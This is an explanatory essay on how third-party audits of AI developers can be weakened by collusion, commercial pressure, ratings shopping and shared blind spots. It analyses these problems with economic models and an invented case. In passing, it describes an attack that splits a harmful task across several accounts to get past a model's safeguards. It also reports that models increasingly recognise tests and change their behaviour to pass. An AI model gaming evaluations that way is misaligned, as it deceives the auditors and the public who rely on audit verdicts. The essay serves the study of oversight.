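# Protecting third-party AI audits from collusion and commercial pressure

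## What third-party AI audits are and how their results can be influenced

In a third-party AI audit, an organisation outside an AI developer assesses the developer's systems, practices or claims. The auditor may try to break a model's safeguards, read internal documents, interview staff or check whether a published safety claim is true. It then issues a verdict that other people act on. These audits are usually compared to financial audits, in which outside accountants examine books that shareholders never see. AI developers also keep much of the relevant evidence confidential, some of it for good reason, so outsiders need someone they trust to examine it for them.

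Usage of the term "audit" varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" for any activity that measures a system or confirms a claim, and "audit" only for a systematic examination by a qualified party. According to the paper, auditing of the most advanced developers, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. By that standard, most of what people now call AI auditing is assessment. This difference matters little here because a developer can influence both by the same means. Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, makes a more relevant distinction between assessors who generate facts, for example by testing a model, and assessors who judge existing evidence. If the developer supplies that evidence, it also determines what is left out.

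The developer being audited is the auditee. The auditor is a verifier, meaning any person, organisation or program whose verdict counts towards the result. Someone must appoint and pay the auditor, and customers, insurers, investors and regulators rely on the result without taking part in the audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developers' own expertise. These benefits help to explain why developers commission audits themselves. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence by who controls the auditor. The lowest grade is self-review, and the highest is an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the auditee and has enforceable access rights. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between,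 because the auditee pays.

In 2026, AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, and the heads of leading developers then promised outside evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). On 29 September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. California enacted two laws on who may audit AI, though Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither requires developers to obtain an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,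 the California legislator behind both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest.

### One audit, from contract to report

Suppose that a developer, Larkspur, has built a model that writes and runs software, and wants an outside auditor to judge whether criminals could use it to break into computer networks. (Larkspur, its auditor and all their figures are invented.) The model refuses openly criminal requests, but an attacker can get everything he needs by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and sending them from several accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that academic researchers demonstrated this technique before anyone found criminals using it, and that outside assessments of safeguards often leave it out. A sound audit would find this fault and fail the model.

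Larkspur first asks three firms how they would run the test. One wants to attack from many accounts at once over two months. Another, Fenwick, offers a standard set of hostile requests, each in a single conversation, and can finish in two weeks. Larkspur hires Fenwick because it is cheaper and quicker, and that choice already makes the test unlikely to find the fault. An outsider would have trouble noticing this. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators generally negotiate these contracts one by one and in confidence, and that developers do not always disclose even which evaluator they used.

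The fee is a flat $500,000, payable whatever Fenwick concludes. This is much better than a fee that depends on a pass. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, states in its published rules that it never accepts funding contingent on results. But even with a flat fee, an auditor may depend too heavily on the client's money. In other industries, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees is usually treated as a warning sign. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of the most advanced AI developers could stay below that level, because there are so few such developers to audit. An auditor may also have other business with the developer. NPR found that Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September 2026 for its first embedded evaluation, already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's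 tools among companies.

The contract limits the audit's scope to "the release version of the model, in conversation with a user". It leaves out attacks across several accounts and the less restricted version that Larkspur's own engineers use. Fenwick's findings may therefore be accurate about the version it tested but misleading about the company. A developer has a fair claim to help define the work, since it knows its systems best. But whoever sets the scope has a good deal of control over the findings, and developers have begun to say publicly what assessors should test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI wants outside assessors to follow.

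Limits on access and time narrow the audit further. Larkspur lets Fenwick send requests to the model but withholds its monitoring logs, and a late change to the model uses up three of the ten working days. SecureBio faced a similar problem in 2026. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR reported from SecureBio's own disclosure that AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI meant to hide anything, and a rushed release schedule would explain the lost day just as well. Whatever the reason, a one-week audit will miss a fault that takes three weeks to find.

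Fenwick asks to speak to staff. Larkspur offers five competent and candid engineers, but the list omits the one who spent the spring arguing for better monitoring across accounts. OpenAI also has some control over interviews in the pilot it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one assessor must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not pre-approved, although assessors may ask for further names.

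Then Fenwick sends Larkspur a draft. It contains the sentence "We did not test attacks from several accounts, and we regard this as a serious gap." Larkspur's lawyers propose "Testing focused on single conversations", which is also true. Auditees need some chance to comment, because auditors make factual mistakes and because a report can show attackers what to do. Brundage and colleagues would let companies respond at fixed points and keep their objections on the record, so that readers can see the exchange. A right to approve the whole text gives a company more control than a right to comment. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it opened with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. The note shows that OpenAI had this power, but not whether OpenAI used it to soften anything. SecureBio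 does not let developers redact unfavourable findings, and it promises to state whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

Readers can seldom detect this kind of editing. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for reports whose conclusions rest on private facts that the report leaves out. Buck doesn't mean it as an insult, since the method lets an auditor inform the public without exposing trade secrets. But a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the auditor reached it carefully or chose it because it was convenient.

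Fenwick accepts the lawyers' sentence, and the model passes. The prospect of another contract influences all these steps, because Larkspur will release another model in six months and Fenwick would like to audit it. Even an auditor that takes no fee has something to lose, because it needs access to unreleased models to do its work. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. To its credit, it disclosed that this access and its work on non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as quoted by NPR.

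### Bribes, pressure, shopping and shared error

Collusion is an agreement in which a verifier gives an undeserved verdict in return for a benefit. A bribe is one example, though the story so far doesn't contain one. It would be a bribe if Fenwick's lead auditor found the fault, a Larkspur executive offered her a lucrative consulting contract to leave it out, and she agreed. The agreement can also be tacit. If both sides understand that a pass brings the next contract, and each acts on that understanding, they have colluded even if neither mentions it.

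Commercial pressure is the influence of fees, repeat business or continued access that makes auditors more lenient without any agreement. Fenwick's staff settle a dozen doubtful calls in the client's favour, and may not know they are doing it. Brundage and colleagues write of "conscious or unconscious bias" in auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate. Commercial pressure can be hard to distinguish from tacit collusion, since either could produce the same lenient report. The distinction still matters because an investigator can hope to find evidence of collusion, such as a payment or an incriminating message, and a penalty can deter people from making the deal. Commercial pressure involves no deal to find or deter, but changing who appoints and pays the auditor might help.

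Ratings shopping means seeking several verdicts and using only the most favourable, and it can work even when every auditor is honest and unbiased. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of passing a faulty model by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer secretly hires three auditors, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With five auditors it is about 41%. The developer then publishes only the best verdict, so the public sees a single honest report. Larkspur did a milder version of this when it compared the three proposals, since it chose a lenient method before any auditor had reached a verdict.

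Shopping and commercial pressure reinforce each other. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl describes how banks before the 2008 crash paid credit rating agencies to grade their packages of loans, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. If one agency refused to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor, so all the agencies knew that refusing meant losing market share.

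In the remaining case, the audit fails even though nobody has done anything wrong. Imagine that a foundation with no stake in Larkspur appoints three auditors, pays them well, promises none of them further work and publishes everything they write. All three test the model with the standard set of hostile requests, one conversation at a time, as is usual in the field. All three pass it, but an attacker with several accounts can still break it, so a customer who relies on the verdict is as badly off as if Larkspur had bribed the auditors. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several verifiers miss the same fault for the same reason.

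The arithmetic shows how much a shared blind spot can take away. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that two verifiers each miss a given fault, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1. The chance that both miss it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two auditors each miss a fault 10% of the time and their misses are unrelated, both miss it only 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time. At a correlation of 1, both miss it 10% of the time, so the second auditor does not improve detection.

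Auditors of AI systems may miss the same problems for several reasons. They may use the same public tests or work from the same documents supplied by the developer. Many now delegate part of the job to AI systems, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues that an auditing program built on the same underlying model as the system it checks will probably share its blind spots. Evaluators also told NPR they were concerned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass, which could affect almost every evaluator at once. If a model can recognise the kind of test that all auditors run, adding more auditors of the same kind will mostly produce more passes, and changing how they are paid would not help.

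### What an undeserved pass is worth

An audit can err by approving a system that should have failed (a false pass) or rejecting one that should have passed (a false fail). Writers on model testing often call a false pass a "false negative", meaning a missed danger. A false fail delays a useful product, costs the developer money and gives other developers a reason to avoid audits. A false pass leaves the danger in place and gives people unwarranted confidence in the system.

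Strict assumptions can make an auditor's ratings less credible. Fenwick could have assumed the worst about the monitoring logs that Larkspur withheld, or made its best guess. According to Buck, making a best guess rewards developers for hiding bad news, while assuming the worst produces ratings that outsiders cannot take at face value and developers can easily discredit. When the ratings project AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor mark on security because the company had disclosed little, some staff at Google DeepMind concluded that the ratings were less credible.

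Even a proper review of the draft by the developer also tends to remove false fails and leave false passes in place. A developer facing a false fail has the data, the motive and the opportunity to prove the auditor wrong. If the error is a false pass, the developer has every reason to keep quiet, and the people it will hurt have not seen the evidence.

Larkspur expects its model to earn $10 million a week, and repairing the fault would take eight weeks, so a fail would cost it $80 million in delayed sales. The audit fee is $500,000. Larkspur could promise Fenwick ten more audits at the same price, each an ordinary contract for real work, and still be $75 million better off than if it had accepted the fail. A pass can also bring benefits not counted here, such as an advantage in government procurement, easier insurance, or (under one of the new California laws, as Mondaq explains) some help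 against legal liability. A developer whose model deserves to pass gets all this from an honest auditor, so the developers with most to gain from a dishonest or timid auditor are those whose models would otherwise fail.

Most of the loss from a false pass falls on the company whose network the attacker enters and on that company's customers. The auditor's own exposure may be small. Scholl cites the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who faced a fine of only $745,000. But Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, was abandoned by its clients after the fraud came out. An auditor considering a lenient verdict has to guess how likely it is to be found out, and whether it would then face a small fine or lose its clients.

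## Economic models of collusion between auditor and auditee

An auditor tempted to pass a faulty system weighs what the client offers against what the auditor would lose if caught. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s, mostly in the cases of tax inspectors, factory supervisors and company accountants. Their models give a fairly exact condition for when an auditor and an auditee will collude, and suggest several ways to prevent it.

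### The condition for preventing a deal

Most of this work builds on Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published as a journal article in 1986). In the model, a principal owns a firm, an agent does the work, and a supervisor collects information for the principal. The agent knows how hard the work is, but the principal cannot observe it. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard it is and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hand over proof or hide it, but cannot invent it. An agent with an easy job will pay the supervisor to hide the proof, because the principal would otherwise pay the agent less. The model assumes that the two can make a secret agreement and that both will keep it, although no court would enforce it.

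In an AI audit, the agent is the developer, the supervisor is the auditor, and the principal is whoever relies on the verdict, such as a regulator or the public. The comparison is imperfect because Tirole's principal hires and pays the supervisor, whereas most AI developers hire and pay their own auditors. Several remedies below need a principal with money and authority, which AI auditing often lacks.

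The condition for preventing collusion takes only a few steps to derive. Let *G* be what the auditee gains from an undeserved pass. Let *R* be the reward that the principal pays an auditor for honestly reporting a fault, *L* the auditor's loss if someone proves its report false, and *q* the probability of that happening. An auditor that accepts a bribe *b* gives up *R* and expects to lose *qL*, so it accepts only if *b* is greater than *R* + *qL*. The auditee will pay at most *G*. If *G* is larger than *R* + *qL*, some bribe will suit them both. The principal therefore prevents a deal only if

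*R* + *qL* ≥ *G*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an undeserved pass is worth $50 million to a developer. An auditor caught in a false report would lose $100 million, and back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of the audit, catch 5% of false reports. With no reward for honesty, the auditor's expected loss from a false report is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. Any bribe between $5 million and $50 million leaves both sides better off, so a purely self-interested auditor would accept it.

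The principal could prevent the collusion by raising the detection rate to 50%, or by keeping it at 5% and paying the auditor $45 million for honestly reporting a fail. A 20% detection rate with a $30 million reward would also work. With 5% detection and no reward, the auditor would have to lose $1 billion if caught.

The detection rate is lower than the share of audits rechecked, unless rechecks catch every false report they examine. If they catch only half, detecting 50% of false reports requires rechecking every audit.

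Heavier penalties for the auditee can make collusion harder to prevent. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) found in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that raising a manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. If a regulator fined the developer $30 million for failing the audit, an undeserved pass would be worth $80 million, and the detection rate needed to prevent collusion would rise from 50% to 80%. A fine for bribery has the opposite effect, because the developer pays it only if someone exposes the deal. At 5% detection, a $200 million fine would make the undeserved pass worth $10 million less to the developer.

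Rewards for honesty are also expensive because the principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, a problem modelled in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996). A reward large enough to stop dishonest auditors from taking bribes also goes to honest ones, who would have refused anyway. If most auditors are honest, tolerating some collusion can be cheaper. For a safety audit, that conclusion depends on how much harm a single false pass can do, and a regulator who expected catastrophic harm would have reason to reject it.

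### Sending a second auditor

The principal can raise the chance of detection by sending someone else to check, instead of paying for honesty. In the 1993 model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. The principal can use the internal auditor routinely and send the external one at random. In the $50 million example, an honest second auditor who always discovers the truth would have to check half of all reports. If each check cost $2 million, the average cost would be $1 million an audit, far less than a $45 million reward. A field trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, later used random back-checks as part of a larger reform.

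Kofman and Lawarrée assume that the external auditor is honest. They drop this assumption in their next model, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), and ask what the principal can do when every available auditor would take a bribe. Having a second auditor check the first only moves the problem, since someone would then have to check the second, and so on. Their solution is for the principal to send both auditors at the same time and have them check each other. If their reports differ, the one who can prove the fault collects a reward and the one who hid it pays a penalty.

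The developer now has to bribe both auditors from the same $50 million, so it can offer each at most $25 million. Suppose the reward and the penalty are both $30 million. Each cell below gives the first auditor's gain and then the second's, in millions of dollars on top of their ordinary fees.

| | Second auditor reports the fault | Second auditor hides the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **First auditor reports the fault** | 0, 0 | 30, −5 |
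| **First auditor hides the fault** | −5, 30 | 25, 25 |

If the second auditor reports the fault, the first gets 0 by reporting it and loses 5 by hiding it. If the second hides the fault, the first gets 30 by reporting it and only 25 by hiding it. Reporting is better in both cases, and the same is true for the second auditor, so both report, even though they would be richer if both hid the fault. The scheme works whenever the reward and the penalty are each larger than the bribe. It costs the principal very little beyond the second fee, because nobody collects the reward when both auditors tell the truth.

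Two full audits every time may still cost too much. The principal could save money by sending the second auditor only occasionally and making the penalty heavier to compensate, but Kofman and Lawarrée show that this can fail however heavy the penalty is. Suppose that after a pass the principal sends a second auditor half the time, and that neither auditor knows whether he is first or second. If each expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be exposed, so the penalty does not deter him. By accepting, he gives up a one-in-three chance of being second and collecting the reward for exposing his colleague. With a reward of $40 million, a bribe of about $13.3 million is enough to persuade him, and the developer can afford up to $33.3 million for each auditor it meets.

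The paper's solution is to sometimes tell the second auditor that he is second. He then knows that the first auditor took a bribe, so he can be sure of the reward if he reports the fault. He will not keep quiet for less than the full reward, and the developer cannot tell whether it is facing an auditor who knows. The first auditor therefore faces a real risk of being caught, and the penalty matters again. If the principal sends a second auditor half the time and tells him he is second in half of those cases, a reward of $41 million and a penalty of $110 million meet the paper's conditions in the $50 million example.

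All this depends on the strong assumptions that each auditor learns the truth perfectly and can prove it, that neither can fabricate a fault without the developer's help, and that the auditors cannot talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée think the ban on communication is reasonable when the principal has a very large pool of auditors to choose from, as a government or a big corporation can. They also note that repeating the game makes collusion more likely. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and they deal repeatedly with each other and with the same developers, so an auditor who exposes another this year may need that auditor's silence the next.

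The assumption of perfect information is even harder to satisfy. An auditor who honestly misses a fault looks the same in this scheme as one who took money to hide it. Honest auditors would then face heavy penalties and might copy one another's methods so that their reports match, which would make common-cause failures more likely. The argument for requiring different kinds of verifiers has to address this problem as well as corruption.

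### Incentives that the auditee cannot see

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) examines whether a principal can make it hard for an agent to know how large a bribe a monitor will accept. In the model, a monitor loses its wage if the principal discovers a false report, so it accepts any bribe larger than the wage multiplied by the chance of discovery. The agent knows exactly how much to offer if every monitor has the same wage and faces the same scrutiny, but has to guess if the principal secretly varies these incentives.

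In their model, the principal mainly wants to stop the agent's misconduct, and cares about bribery because it protects misconduct. Suppose a developer could save $25 million by leaving out a safeguard, and that an honest audit would then cost it $50 million. Even if bribery remains possible, the principal can make leaving out the safeguard unprofitable by raising the cost of the bribe to $25 million. If a caught auditor loses $100 million, a detection rate of 25% is enough to make the auditor demand that much.

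Now suppose the principal back-checks half of the auditors at the 25% detection rate and never checks the others. Each auditor knows which group it is in, but the developer does not. The developer can offer $25 million, which every auditor will accept but which uses up everything it saved. Or it can offer a token sum, which only the unchecked auditors will accept. It would then face a $50 million loss half the time, which on average cancels the savings. The developer therefore still gains nothing by leaving out the safeguard, even though the average detection rate has fallen from 25% to 12.5%. Ortner and Chassang calculate that when the penalty for misconduct is at least twice the benefit, random incentives can cut the cost of deterrence by more than half.

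They compare this to Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who couldn't tell an officer from an ordinary inspector had to risk arrest or offer far more than an ordinary inspector would want.

This protection has a gap that matters for AI. A developer may do everything it reasonably can and still end up with a faulty model. It did not cut corners, so there was no earlier choice for incentives to deter, and a pass is now worth the full $50 million. In the example, it can offer any auditor $25 million and still gain $25 million. Incentives just high enough to discourage cutting corners are too weak to stop a developer from bribing an auditor to pass a model that is faulty by accident. To prevent that, the principal has to return to the original condition and use the full value of the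 pass.

Random incentives can also backfire. Auditors already differ in their scruples, and the developer cannot see these differences either. Ortner and Chassang model scruples as each monitor's private cost of lying. If all but a few monitors have strong scruples, reducing scrutiny on some can make more monitors willing to accept a given bribe than increasing scrutiny on others deters. A uniform policy is then better. The right choice depends on how scruples are distributed among auditors, which a regulator is unlikely to know.

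The paper offers a practical way around this. A principal that already gives monitors varied incentives can compare how often each group reports misconduct while the agents' behaviour stays the same. It should then move gradually towards the incentives that produce more reports. The comparison has to be within one policy, because a rise in total reports after a reform could mean either more misconduct or more honest monitors. The method needs many audits, so a regulator that sees a dozen a year would struggle to learn much from it.

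For the secrecy to last, an auditor must not be able to prove to the developer how much scrutiny it faces. The principal must also keep its promise to scrutinise some auditors heavily, even when money is short. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying scrutiny rather than wages, since unequal pay may seem unfair and the level of scrutiny is rarely written into a contract that an auditor could show to anyone. Over several rounds with the same few auditors, a developer might still work out which of them the regulator scrutinises heavily.

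### When future fees keep a certifier honest

Auditors often respond to worries about bribery by pointing to their reputation, since one dishonest report could drive away every future client. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out when this threat is strong enough to deter bribery.

In each period of his model, a new seller arrives with one item whose quality is between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows the quality, and buyers pay what they believe the item is worth. Without certification, every item sells for the average quality, 1/2. A certifier offers to inspect the item and announce its true quality for a fee *p*. Sellers with items of quality above 2*p* accept, and the rest sell uncertified for *p*, the average quality of their items. If an inspection costs the certifier *c*, it earns an average of (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) per period.

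The owner of a poor item can sell it for *p* without a certificate or for 1 with a false top certificate, so he would pay up to 1 − *p* for the false one. But buyers discover the true quality once they use the item, and they never trust a dishonest certifier again. The certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much as the bribe:

[*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) ≥ *λ*(1 − *p*).

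Here *δ* is the value today of a dollar earned next period, and *λ* is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the certifier. If inspections are free and bribes are in cash (*c* = 0 and *λ* = 1), the most profitable fee is 0.25. The certifier then earns 0.125 a period and could collect a bribe of almost 0.75. For it to refuse the bribe, its future business must be worth six periods of profit, so *δ* must be at least about 0.86.

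In Strausz's model, a certifier that cares somewhat less about the future may have to charge more than the monopoly price to stay honest. When the fee is higher, better goods go uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified goods and so reduces what a seller would pay for a false certificate. Competition that lowers fees makes false certificates more valuable to sellers and leaves certifiers with less to lose. Strausz also finds that honesty is easier to sustain when one certifier handles all the business. If two certifiers split the market, each has half as much future profit at stake, but a bribe is just as tempting. A regulator that wants several competing AI auditors would have to accept that reputation will do less to keep them honest, or find another way to give them more to lose.

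The number and size of clients matter as much. Suppose two auditing firms both value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. The first certifies 5,000 household appliances a year at a profit of $4,000 each. Its future profits are worth $180 million today, while a false certificate might be worth $1 million to a manufacturer. The second audits ten AI systems a year at a profit of $200,000 each, so its future profits are worth $18 million. If an undeserved pass is worth $50 million to one of its clients, that client can offer the auditor more than all its future profits are worth, even if the truth is certain to come out within a year.

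Strausz's buyers learn an item's quality as soon as they use it, but in practice a false pass may be discovered late or never. An AI model with weak safeguards can be in service for years before a criminal exploits them, and even then investigators may not be able to show that the auditor knew. If the chance of exposure is 5% and it comes early in the fifth year, before that year's profits, the second firm's expected loss is only about $600,000. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor's reputation reflects good work or just a lack of reasons to question it. Strausz observes that known cases of capture are relatively rare and that certifiers in general seem to resist it. This is fair evidence for products whose defects show up quickly, but much weaker evidence where most false passes would never be discovered.

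Repeat business can also make an auditor less honest. An AI developer can punish an honest auditor by taking its business elsewhere, whereas each seller in the basic model leaves the market after one sale. If one client supplies three of the second firm's ten annual audits, losing that client would cost the firm about $5.4 million in today's money, nine times its expected loss from a false pass. Because of this commercial pressure, the firm would be better off passing a faulty model even if the client offered no bribe.

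Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, suggest that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by publishing less precise results. A broad grade covers good and mediocre products alike, so buyers pay less for a product that carries it, and a seller has less reason to bribe the certifier for it. Honest reports also become less useful. An AI auditor that published only a broad grade would leave readers with less evidence for checking its reasoning.

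### Where the assumptions fail

These models rely mainly on large penalties, which real auditors often cannot pay. An auditor has limited liability if it can lose only up to a certain amount. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, point out that without such a limit the principal could solve the problem by threatening an infinite punishment that nobody would ever have to suffer. With the limit, it may be impossible to deter a small auditor through penalties alone. Suppose that Fenwick, the invented audit firm, has total assets and future profits worth $10 million. Even if back-checks caught every false report, Fenwick would need a reward of $40 million to turn down a $50 million bribe. At 5% detection, the $745,000 fine that FTX's accountants faced would amount to an expected loss of about $37,000. Professional bans and prison sentences can deter people who have little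 money to lose, but they are less certain because they require proof of intent.

Bribes can also take forms other than cash. Strausz notes that Andersen received no direct monetary bribes from Enron but allegedly obtained lucrative additional work in return for favourable certification. He treats this kind of payment as less efficient than cash because the certifier receives only part of its value. If half is lost, a client willing to spend $50 million can offer the auditor only $25 million worth of benefit, and a 25% detection rate would be enough. However, some favours, such as early access to an unreleased model or a promised job, can cost the developer little and still be valuable to the auditor. A ban on cash payments would not cover these favours, which can look like ordinary business.

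A developer may also pay the auditor not to look for problems. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from an earlier agreement to stop monitoring. The earlier agreement leaves the auditor with no hidden evidence for an investigator to find, and saves the auditor the cost of a proper test. Strausz describes a German laboratory whose 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease led to a recall of meat from 26,000 cattle, and attributes the scandal mainly to the laboratory's wish to cut costs. A back-check that only compares an audit report with the auditor's files would not catch skipped or unreliable tests, so someone has to repeat the tests.

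A large reward for reporting faults creates a danger for honest developers. An auditor that earns $45 million for a fail can threaten to fail a sound model unless the developer pays. Khalil and colleagues call this extortion and consider it worse than bribery, because it makes people pay even when they have behaved well, whereas a bribe at least costs the guilty something. In their model, the rewards that stop bribery also encourage extortion. The principal should always prevent extortion, and may have to tolerate some bribery to do so.

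How serious this is depends on the evidence. In the economic model, an auditor can hide favourable results alone but can forge results only with the auditee's help. An AI auditor who claims to have broken an AI model's safeguards can be asked to do it again in front of a third party. A claim that a company's safety culture is poor or that its monitoring is inadequate is much harder to test. Large rewards are therefore safer for faults that someone else can reproduce. Letting the developer appeal to a different auditor would also help, but the process would have to let it challenge a false fail without letting it shop for a false pass.

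Finally, a developer can threaten the auditor. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an agent who can retaliate against anyone likely to have reported him. If the principal intervenes after every complaint and never otherwise, the agent can tell from each intervention who complained, so he can silence the monitor by threatening revenge. The principal has to make interventions a less reliable sign of a complaint, for instance by investigating some agents whom nobody has reported and waiting before acting on some complaints. Random back-checks can do the same for audits. If a regulator sometimes reopens audits without any complaint, a developer whose audit it reopens cannot be sure that the auditor said anything, and has less reason to cut off the auditor's access to its next model.

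## The argument for requiring different kinds of verifier to agree

Making a single auditor too expensive to bribe requires large rewards, heavy penalties or a high chance of detection, and AI auditing may offer none of them. A regulator could instead require several verifiers to approve a system, under an agreement rule that sets how many must approve and of which kinds. In the strictest version, every verifier must approve, and they must be structurally different, meaning they differ in who pays and appoints them, what they lose by being wrong, and which methods and evidence they use. A developer would then have to corrupt each one separately, and verifiers who work differently should seldom miss the same fault.

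### What it costs to corrupt each rule

Suppose that Larkspur, the invented developer, has a faulty model, and that an undeserved pass is worth $50 million to the company. Three verifiers examine the model. Fenwick, the commercial audit firm, has little to lose and would approve the model for $5 million. An insurer that must pay claims if the model causes damage would want $20 million. A public testing institute, whose officials would risk their careers and perhaps prison, would want $60 million.

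If Larkspur needs only one approval, it pays Fenwick $5 million. If it needs two of the three, it pays Fenwick and the insurer a total of $25 million, which is half of what the pass is worth. If it needs all three, it would have to pay $85 million, which is $35 million more than the pass is worth.

More verifiers of the same kind would add much less. Three firms like Fenwick would cost only $15 million together, even if all three had to approve.

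A regulator who knew these prices could rely on the institute alone, because bribing it would cost more than the pass is worth. But nobody outside knows what it would take to corrupt a particular verifier, and the amount can change when a new director arrives or a budget shrinks. If the institute's price turned out to be $30 million, Larkspur could afford to bribe it, but bribing all three verifiers would still cost $55 million. Requiring all three to approve protects against a mistake about which one is hard to corrupt.

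If one developer funds every verifier, the prices of bribing them all fall together. Suppose each of the three expects $20 million of future income from Larkspur, and Larkspur can withdraw it if they fail the model. Fenwick and the insurer would then lose more by failing the model than by passing it, so neither needs a bribe. The institute's price drops to $40 million, so Larkspur can get all three approvals for that amount, which it can afford.

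*A Capture Theory of Committees* finds that committee members treat a bribe and an equally large threat as equivalent, but that the person trying to influence them prefers the threat, because he doesn't have to carry it out if the committee approves his project. The paper therefore recommends enlarging the committee or spending money to shield its members from outside influence. For AI audits, shielding would mean taking away the developer's power to withhold payment. Developers could still pay for the verifiers through a compulsory levy, as long as they could not withhold it from a verifier that gave them a failing result.

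### Bribing a committee for almost nothing

The $25 million price of bribing verifiers under a two-of-three rule assumes that each is held accountable for its own verdict. If they are held accountable only for their joint decision, the price can fall almost to zero, as *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed.

Suppose the three verifiers sit on a panel that issues one verdict by majority vote. If the panel passes a faulty model, they lose $5 million, $20 million and $60 million respectively, regardless of how each voted. Larkspur promises each verifier $1,000 for voting to pass, plus full compensation for its loss if its vote proves decisive. If the other two verifiers agree with each other, the insurer's vote changes nothing, so it gains $1,000 by voting to pass. If they disagree, the insurer's vote decides the result, but Larkspur would cover any loss from voting to pass, so the insurer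 still comes out $1,000 ahead. The same reasoning applies to Fenwick and the institute, so all three vote to pass. No vote is decisive, because any one verifier could have voted the other way without changing the result, and Larkspur therefore owes them only $3,000 in total.

The trick works for committees of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. If all three verifiers must approve, every approval is decisive, so Larkspur would have to pay the full $85 million. The trick also requires Larkspur to see how each verifier voted, and the verifiers to trust Larkspur to keep its promises.

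Dal Bó finds that this nearly free influence disappears when voters suffer for casting the wrong vote, whatever the committee decides. An auditor that signs and publishes its own report runs that risk, because a later investigation can show that this particular auditor was wrong. Publishing only a panel's joint verdict removes the risk. Secret votes do prevent a briber from checking whether he got what he paid for, and Dal Bó recommends them where voters suffer mainly from the decision itself. Auditors suffer mainly from being wrong in public, which favours publishing each verdict under the auditor's name.

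### The chance that two verifiers miss the same fault

Bribery aside, a second verifier helps only if it finds faults that the first missed. How often that happens depends on how strongly their misses are correlated.

Let *M*₁ equal 1 if one verifier misses a given fault and 0 if it finds it, and let *M*₂ do the same for another verifier. If each misses the fault with probability *p*, *M*₁ and *M*₂ both have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The product *M*₁*M*₂ equals 1 only when both miss, so their covariance is the chance that both miss minus *p*². The correlation *ρ* is this covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

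Pr(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two verifiers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.4375, both will miss 4.94% of faults (0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09). Adding the second verifier therefore cuts missed faults by about half, whereas an independent one would cut them by 90%.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* derives the figure of 0.4375 from a panel of nine AI judges that carried only about as much information as two independent ones. A group of *n* similar verifiers with correlation *ρ* is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which equals two for nine judges when *ρ* is 0.4375. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.3 independent ones. The judges were rating text, not auditing, so their correlation is at best a rough guide to that of auditors.

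### The floor that similar verifiers cannot cross

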